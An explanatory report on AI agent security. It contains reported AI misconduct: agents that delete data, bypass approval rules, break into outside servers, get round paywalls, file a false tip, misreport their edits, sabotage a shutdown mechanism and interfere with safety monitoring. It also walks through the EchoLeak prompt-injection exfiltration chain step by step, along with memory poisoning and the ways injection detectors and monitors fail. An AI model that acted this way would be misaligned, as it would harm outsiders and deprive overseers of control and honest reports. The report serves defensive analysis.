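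Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for the model. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for such instructions, but the email never mentioned AI and read as if it were addressed to the human recipient. The classifier let it through.
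2. The attacker then had to wait for Copilot to retrieve the email. To make this likely, the email was long and had sections on ordinary office subjects, such as leave of absence, each with a copy of the instructions. An employee's question on any of these subjects could bring one of them into the context.
3. The instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address belonging to the attacker.
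4. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them. The attacker used this to insert an image instead of a link, because a browser loads images without waiting for a click.
5. The browser was set to load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server and delivered the stolen information as part of the address.

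The employee asked a normal question and got an answer, perhaps with what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot did not list it as a source. The attack could have exposed anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and applied it on its own servers in May. It published an advisory on 11 June 2025, the day Aim Labs made its research public. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to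 steal data from a production system, though the evidence suggests that it was only demonstrated against a real product and caused no harm.

EchoLeak supports the view that the weakness lies in the model, but less fully than its reputation suggests. The attack began when the model followed instructions in a stranger's email. According to Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks, no setting available to an administrator could have prevented it. Copilot also needed the access it used, since it can't answer questions about an employee's files without reading them. But the data got out through a faulty link filter and an overly broad list of approved domains, which are conventional flaws that Microsoft could repair. Reddy and Gujral report that the company's changes included stripping the unusual links and embedded images from incoming material. This closed the route that Aim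 Labs had found, but the model still could not tell an outsider's instructions from an employee's.

### Criminal use in 2026

Two reports from April 2026 describe injection attempts on the public web. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, looking for known patterns of injected instructions. The search covered blogs, forums and other static sites, but not social media. Google's researchers used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. According to SecurityWeek, most of the categories were not criminal, such as pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to improve a site's search ranking and helpful guidance for agents.

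Some pages were malicious, including a few with commands meant to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought these commands too simple to be likely to succeed. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google judged that most of the authors were individuals running experiments or pranks, and that they had not copied the advanced methods in recent research.

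The other report comes from Forcepoint, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the threat. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that Forcepoint's researchers searched public websites using software that flagged familiar phrases, and found real attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft, which also sells security products, on attempts to manipulate the memory of AI systems for profit. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning, and its aim is to influence what an assistant recommends.

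These reports show that people are planting injections, some of them to cause harm, but they don't measure victims or losses. The 32% is a relative increase, which could be large or trivial depending on how many malicious pages there were to begin with. Searching for known phrases also finds the crudest attacks most easily. It would miss an email written like EchoLeak's, with no mention of AI and no familiar phrase, so skilled criminals could be more active than the figures suggest. The malicious OpenClaw skills, like Google's findings, suggest that criminals who target agent users have mostly relied on older methods, such as persuading someone to install malware.

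### Training models to resist

AI developers reply that a model can learn to resist injection even if no built-in mechanism forces it to. They can train it on examples in which a document or tool result conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for following the user. Developers call the resulting order of priority an instruction hierarchy.

Newer models sometimes resist injection attacks much better. Microsoft reports that these attacks worked against smaller models such as GPT-4o in a simulated marketplace, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. It also reports that even advanced models such as GPT-5 struggled in a network of agents. But it doesn't report how Claude did there, so the results don't show that a model that resists attacks in other settings would fail in a network.

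Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether instructions hidden in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code could make six models from 2026 save a false memory about the user. They gave each model its own system prompt and, where they could, presented documents and memory tools as that model's product does, so the differences between models partly reflect the software around them. The table gives the results when the model itself decides what to save. Some of the false memories concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, and others concerned actions the agent should take. The last column shows how often an agent took such an action after retrieving the false memory for a related task.

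| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude's 6.5% is far below GPT-5.4's 97%. The researchers think Claude's resistance to false instructions about actions may come from safety training, because it largely persisted when they ran Claude in more permissive setups designed for other models. Claude also explicitly refused to save untrusted material more often than the others. It resisted far less once the hostile text had become one of its own memories. GPT-5.5 did about as badly as GPT-5.4, so a newer version was not always safer.

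The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. The researchers also added a warning against saving memories from outside documents and used an automated search to improve its wording. With this warning, Claude and Gemini saved none of the false memories, even after the researchers adapted the attack to it. This result is the strongest evidence for the developers' reply. The same warning was much less effective for Kimi-K2.6. With it, the original attack succeeded 6.2% of the time for preferences and beliefs, but the adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time.

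The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live web products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of the 25 attacks. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so this result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is.

A suspicious model can create a different problem by blocking legitimate work. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, put a forged approval into a document that one agent retrieved and another had to review. The reviewing agent, which used an open model from Google's Gemma family, never approved an unsafe task. But it found the forged approval so suspicious that it blocked between 49% and 59% of the legitimate tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have been fairly successful.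 When the researchers added a step that removed the forgery before the review, the figure fell to 7%.

### Why a lower rate is not a boundary

An attack success rate measures a model's response only to the attacks tested. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a simple method from earlier research, which hid a false preference or belief in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved it to memory in 4.2% of cases. When they used their own method, which a language model had improved over many rounds, the rate was 99.8%. A developer who had tested only the fake review would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites similar results for published defences, where attackers who adapted to twelve of them achieved success rates above 90% against most.

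Attackers can also try again. If an attack works 6.5% of the time and each attempt is independent, 25 attempts give about a four in five chance of at least one success, and 25 emails cost almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores an email once will probably ignore an identical copy, but an attacker can vary the wording. In the AgentWorm trials, the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three. Repeating an SQL injection attempt does not help against a parameterised query, because every attempt fails for the same reason.

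The problem grows when agents infect one another. Zhang and colleagues modelled a population of 40,000 agents in which each infected agent meets five others per cycle and owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle. Even with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model they tested, about 95% of the population ended up infected. Real agents don't mix so evenly or all run the same model, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that infection rates may need to be very low to prevent an outbreak. Under the paper's assumptions, an infected agent has roughly a hundred chances to infect others before someone cleans it up, so the outbreak dies out only if each chance succeeds about 1% of the time or less.

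No security measure is perfect, and organisations manage the risks that a thief will guess a password or an employee will fall for a fraudulent email, but neither risk is quite like that of an attack on a model. The chance of guessing a long random password is known, and a cleverer thief can't improve it. Nobody can calculate the chance that an attack on a model will succeed, because it depends on attacks that people haven't invented yet. Agents are more like employees, in that an organisation can limit what each one can do. But employees differ from one another, whereas thousands of agents may share a model. Twelve of the fifteen trading systems in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* used models from the GPT-4 family, so a text that worked against one might well work against the others. Using different models offers only partial protection, since the memory attacks that Yang and colleagues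 refined against GPT-5.6 Luna also worked on three other models.

AI developers don't generally claim to have solved the problem. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not something "you 'solve' and move on" from. Lower rates of successful attacks are still useful because they protect users from crude attacks like those Google found on the web, and they force skilled attackers to work harder and make more failed attempts, which someone might notice. But only a limit outside the model could assure the hospital that a patient's record will never be sent to the wrong clinic.

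Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop attacks that rely on false information. The email about a supplier's new bank details contains a false statement rather than an instruction, and the assistant is supposed to learn facts from emails. Fourteen of the fifteen trading systems read the news, so a false report could lead them to make bad trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites earlier research in which planting five false passages per question corrupted the answers of document-search systems 90% of the time. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a visitor from giving the database commands, but the database will still store a false address if the visitor types one.

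## The view that an agent can cause a security incident without an attacker

An agent that ignored strangers' instructions and checked all their claims could still do harm with the access its owner gave it. Suppose the owner of the email assistant asks it to free up space in a full mailbox, and it deletes five years of correspondence with a client, including the only copy of a contract. The owner has lost data that an attacker might have destroyed, even though nobody attacked the assistant and the mail server accepted its token as usual.

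Security engineers usually plan defences around a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. A threat model that begins with an adversary does not cover the deleted contract. People who hold this view think the omission is especially serious for agents. A script can fail only within the steps its programmer wrote, but an agent looks for some way to complete its task, and if a rule blocks the obvious way, it may find one that nobody thought to forbid. It often does so with valid credentials, so controls designed to keep outsiders out do not stop it.

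The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover such failures under "behaviour risks", and both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed harmful actions by their own models. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from advanced AI, Mallah (2026) warns of a "synthetic insider threat". An agent's access is authorised, it has no colleagues who might notice it acting strangely, and it can gather data and credentials through steps that individually break no rules. Mallah adds that an agent able to find its way around a complex organisation could in principle also work out how the organisation monitors it and avoid setting off an alarm.

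The evidence that agents go too far while trying to finish a job is much stronger than the evidence that they act as patient insiders. Mallah cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. These tests suggest that a model may resist interruption, but a patient insider would have to do much more. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four break-ins by its models and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

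### Four causes

The simplest cause is an agent misreading what its user wants. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database meant for large companies without checking the size of the dataset or the prices. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

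In specification gaming, an agent meets a literal goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. An assistant told to empty an inbox could archive every message unread.

An agent may also work around a restriction. Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The agent may fully understand both the task and the restriction.

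An agent deceives people when it deliberately gives them a false picture of what it has done. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and hiding a change to code. But a false report is not always deception. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without changing existing code. The agent modified a configuration file anyway, then falsely reported that it had undone the change. It may have been trying to hide the change, or it may simply have failed to check.

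The same action can have any of these causes, so investigators need evidence about what would have changed it:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Misread intent | The agent behaves properly once someone supplies the missing information about what the owner wants. |
| Specification gaming | The agent drops the harmful method when someone rewrites the goal or the scoring rule to match its purpose. |
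| Working around a restriction | The log shows a refusal followed by another route to the same result. The agent uses the normal route if it is open. |
| Deception | The agent's context contains the fact that its report denies, and its account changes with who it expects to read it. |

Most of these checks involve rerunning the agent from the same point with one thing changed. The company that ran the agent can do this if it kept a full record of the context. The people harmed usually can't, so they have to rely on the company's explanation.

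### Documented cases

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, quote the agent's admission that it "deleted the entire database without permission". The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The freeze was explicit, so an unclear request is an unlikely explanation. The agent may have lost track of the freeze or disregarded it. In either case, the database carried out the command, so the freeze had not changed the agent's access rights.

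Wang and colleagues also describe a 2025 failure at Amazon, where an agent called Kiro was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The outage affected many people who had never used the agent.

The Australian gym-booking case, which ABC News reported on 10 August 2026, was much smaller but also harmed an outsider. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate used the case to illustrate specification gaming. The assistant did what its user asked, but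 in a way the user had not approved. It was arguably also working around a restriction, since the gym limited advance bookings.

The Medicare portal case looks more like a conventional break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June. On 18 June it gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A flaw in the public reporting page let it run its own commands on the server without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

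OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. The company has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays within the government. Coker reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

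To the agency that ran the portal, the agent was an intruder, even if no person had set out to break in. The agency had given the agent no special access to restrict, and its defence was the ordinary one of finding and fixing the flaw in its server. Only OpenAI could have limited which outside systems the agent could contact. The breach also fits the legal definition of an incident more easily than the edited calendar invitation does, because the agent had no lawful authority to read the non-public files.

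Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of their own web-reading tool. The restricted data included vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that this data usually costs money, and that Claude got it by requesting an access token from the dashboard without any person's authorisation. Claude did not access or change any voter registration records.

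On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide. It used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip claiming to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

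The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The department learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them in October, and called the delay unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports that officials criticized the company for taking two months to contact the police.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to persistence, but that explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because no restriction was blocking the model. It seems more likely that the model misread what was intended, perhaps treating the form as practice material. A list of forbidden actions can't cover everything a sensible person would know not to do. The tip was false and could have misled an investigator, but that doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead one.

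Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated its own products and did not publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it reviewed. The report therefore shows that the incidents happened, but does not show how often they did.

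### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, and it later found a fourth. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In their written reasoning, the models regularly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic at first took the incidents to be operational failures by models that did not know they were attacking anyone real. It later had to revise that explanation.

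By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers questioned the models afterwards, looked at their internal activity, and re-ran them from points in the original record after editing the evidence. The re-runs showed a difference between two cases that had looked alike.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This is what we would expect if the model had misread the intent behind the exercise, although it was reckless not to check.

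Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains little of what it did. Copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the preceding work were also much more likely to think the results came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and calls this biased reasoning.

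Mythos 5 also showed some hints of deception. It was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. But it had not tried to conceal its actions during the incident, and Anthropic considers the evidence from the model's internal activity weak.

These findings also limit what anyone can learn from the Replit agent's admission. The agent accurately reported the deletion, as the missing database confirmed, but any reasons it gave afterwards would need the same kind of testing.

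### How often models cross a boundary

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar cybersecurity exercise with Mythos 5 and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, and the task called for hacking, so this rate can't be applied to an office assistant.

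Anthropic later recreated parts of the break-ins in a simulated exercise that a model could complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The drop is large, but Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The exercise also measures only how often a model uses an available opening, not how often agents encounter such openings at work or how much damage they do afterwards. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents sometimes interfered with the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in October 2026.

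### Failures that spread between agents

A mistake by one agent can become another agent's input. For example, a warehouse agent might misread a delivery of 12 crates as 12 single items and record a shortage. The procurement agent then orders more, the payment agent matches the invoice to the order and pays it, and a budgeting agent cancels a different purchase to cover the cost. Every agent after the first has acted correctly on the information it had. Controls that stop fraudulent payments would not block this one, because it matches a genuine order.

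*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this mechanism. The study analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found recurring patterns in which a fault in one component showed up as a symptom in another. The most common root cause, at 28%, was mismatched data structures, as when a model produces output in a form that the next program isn't designed to accept. Weak error handling and limited logs often hid the origin of a fault. The study supports the idea that failures spread, but its statistical associations don't establish causes. It also covers links between the parts of agent software, so it doesn't show how often failures pass between separate agents.

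Agents can also fail together without exchanging anything. If a thousand agents use the same model and it misinterprets a new invoice format, they may all make the same mistake at once. Mallah argues that the total risk from such correlated failures could be orders of magnitude larger than the risk from one agent.

He also argues that a group of agents can do things that none of their designers intended, and that monitoring each agent separately would miss this. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he says agents created a religion, hired people and produced new malware. This example is less convincing than the warehouse one, because people set up those agents and may have prompted some of their behavior. The warehouse failure requires only ordinary trust between agents, and an owner could contain it by checking the original delivery record before paying.

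### Security threats or reliability faults

Critics can object that these are reliability faults, and that calling them security threats confuses two kinds of work. Some of the research makes this distinction. Al Hasan and Biswas, who confirmed 547 failures in programming tools, classify them as "operational safety" problems, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use, rather than malicious exploitation. Shah and colleagues treat agent failures as bugs for developers to diagnose. The distinction is useful because attackers, unlike bugs, search for the most damaging weakness and adapt when someone fixes it. Testing and backups can therefore work better against bugs than against attackers, and a security team that had to investigate every bug would have little time for anything else.

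Supporters of this view reply that the victim's loss is the same either way. A deleted database is a loss of integrity and availability whether a criminal or a helpful agent deleted it, and NIST's definition of a threat includes harmful events that nobody intended. The same access controls also protect against both attacks and accidents. If the Replit agent had lacked permission to delete the live database, it could not have done so, whether hijacked or mistaken. Anthropic believes that its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its response includes ordinary containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

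The objection is reasonable for the $2,400 cloud bill, which a spending limit and a monthly check would have caught, but much less convincing for the Medicare portal. An agent that exploits a flaw in someone else's server causes the owner the same problem as a human intruder, and an agent that tries another route after each refusal is adapting much as an attacker would. It makes sense to treat such boundary crossings as security incidents even when nobody intended them, and to leave plain errors to the people who maintain the software.

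The two kinds of incident still need different responses. After an attack, an organisation can shut the attacker out and replace the stolen keys. If the agent acted on its own, there is no attacker to shut out, and every copy with the same model, instructions and access may do the same thing. A filter for hostile text would find none. Narrower permissions may not help either, since the gym assistant needed to make bookings to be useful. The gym's server had to enforce the booking window and stop one customer's assistant from changing another customer's place in the queue.

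## Whether an attack can be recognised while the agent is running

If an organisation can't narrow an agent's access any further and can't rely on the model to resist manipulation, it can still try to notice an attack in time to stop it. Banks protect card payments partly this way, by declining purchases that look unusual for the customer. With agents, harmful events are often harder to tell from harmless ones.

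Malicious text can look like ordinary text, as the EchoLeak email did to Microsoft's classifier. The wording alone may not show whether an instruction is legitimate, because that depends on who gave it and for what task. If the owner has asked the assistant to send clients any documents they request, a client's email asking for the contract is legitimate, but the same words from anyone else may be an attack. A detector that checks only the wording can't distinguish these cases.

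The agent's behaviour may look normal too. A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, and if a hospital's agent sends records to outside clinics all day, a harmful message differs from a routine one only in which clinic receives it. The harm may also come much later, as with a poisoned memory. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, notes that an injection's effects may not show until the agent has taken many intermediate actions.

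### Screening what the agent reads

An input classifier is a small model that checks each tool result before the harness adds it to the context. It gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the harness can remove the text, stop the task or add a warning for the agent. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

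*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen such detectors on the text that agents actually receive. To obtain results that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of test tasks without running a language model, then planted published attacks in copies of those results. The two sets are AgentDojo, which covers office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table shows six of the detectors, and its last three columns give detection rates with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives.

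| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged by default | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
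| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA, so a buyer who chose by that score would have picked it, but it had one of the worst scores on AgentDojo. In one banking task, it gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It had also seen most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it detected those no better than sentences it had never seen. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and any of the test sets, but that data included inputs that look like tool results. Detectors therefore seem to work on text whose form resembles their training data.

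Even the better detectors missed most injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. Liu also chose each 1% threshold using the test data and used only fixed attacks, so the detection rates are probably higher than an organisation would get in practice.

Other tests gave much worse results. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) combined several test sets, including one of harmless prompts meant to provoke false alarms. At a 1% false positive rate, the methods it compared caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks, and the paper concludes that none could safely block text automatically on that mixture. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) suggests one reason for false alarms. The words that a simple detector most associated with attacks included "system", "internal", "guidelines" and "instructions", which also appear in ordinary notices from IT departments.

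A probe is a related kind of detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. Probes have scored well in published tests, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that the usual test data lets them rely on shortcuts. The harmless examples come from other points in attacked conversations, so a probe may learn where injections tend to appear in a conversation, or how long they are.

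### Asking a second model

A small classifier usually isn't given the user's request. An organisation can instead give a second language model the request and a tool result, and ask whether the result is meant to make the assistant do something else. Liu tried this with two general-purpose models, which detected between 54% and 78% of injections in the two sets of agent tasks at a 1% false positive rate. The best classifiers detected more, but Liu tested each model with only one prompt.

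The wording of a judge's prompt greatly affects its results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of a prompt. With one, the judge detected 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives, and with another it detected 93% with 18.9% false positives. An organisation could change its security this much by editing a paragraph of instructions, perhaps without realising it.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, found the same sensitivity in agents that had to decide for themselves whether an email was phishing. The study tested 11 models with 10 sets of instructions and 2,000 synthetic emails. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails under instructions that put security first, and 97% under instructions that put efficiency first. Agents given the best instructions detected 93.7% of phishing emails, with 3.8% false positives. These instructions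 used a rule based on a feature that nearly all the legitimate emails in the test shared, and false positives rose sharply on legitimate emails without it. When attackers adapted to the rule, the detection rate under instructions of this type fell by up to half. In most cases where the models wrongly accepted an email, their explanations were consistent with the rule, so they had followed their instructions.

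A model that screens text for prompt injections can itself be injected by the text it reads, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

### Checking whether an action fits the request

A detector can avoid the hostile text altogether by looking at what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check of this kind for its programming agent:

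1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without a check.
2. For other actions, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the proposed one. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still objects, the harness refuses the call and tells the agent why, so the agent can look for a safer way.

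The harness withholds tool results from the checking model, so an injected instruction in an email or web page never reaches it directly. The harness also withholds the agent's explanations, because a hijacked or overeager agent could write a persuasive justification. The checking model only has to judge whether an action fits the user's request. Sending passwords to an outside address doesn't fit a request for a bug fix, whether an attacker or a mistake led the agent to try it.

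On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick step flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. The full check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to overwrite the project's history.

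Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a newer version of the automatic check with human reviewers. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product, but the gap is large enough to suggest that asking a person to approve every action provides much less protection than it seems to.

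Meta's AlignmentCheck works similarly, asking a model whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on recorded sessions. On AgentDojo, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. On AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, it flagged 87% of attacked sessions but also 31% of the others, some of which were harmless sessions designed to be difficult. A check that works well in one setting may therefore interrupt far too much work in another.

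### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

To detect anomalies, an organisation records an agent's tool calls for a while, summarises them as a baseline of normal behaviour, and compares each new session with it. A procurement agent might normally make thirty payments a day to known suppliers during working hours, so a large payment to a new supplier at three in the morning would trigger an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using such baselines and checking whether an agent's actions match its stated intentions.

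Detecting attacks by looking for unusual behaviour is difficult because people use agents partly to handle varied work. A payment made at night may be for an urgent repair, and an attacker who asks for a normal-looking payment during the day may not trigger an alert.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors trained on both normal and hijacked sessions, a method similar to baseline detection. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that read the order of tool calls scored 0.936 when it could recognise every tool, but 0.674 when the researchers hid all the tools' names. Training the detectors with some names missing made this drop smaller. Without such training, a detector would get steadily worse in an organisation that often gives its agents new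 tools.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. One type scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, largely by recognising a few attack phrases that appeared in almost every attacked session. It had learned little about how a hijacked agent behaves. Some detectors also relied on a feature that attackers control. When the researchers changed that feature, one detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, though they didn't test whether the altered attacks would still have fooled an agent.

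### When attacks are rare

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless items vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company's agents read one million items a day, of which one in 10,000, or 100, is malicious. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 95 of the malicious items and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 0.94% of that day's 10,094 alerts would be real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

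Detecting every attack would add only five real alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless items, roughly a hundredth of the 1% rate in the example.

Published tests often hide this problem. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. They recalculated the results for a setting where 2% of sessions are attacks, which is still far more than in the illustration. At that rate, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every real one. PIDS-Bench reports the same effect for a detector based on the DeBERTa model. When one item in ten was malicious, 89% of its alerts were real. That share fell to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

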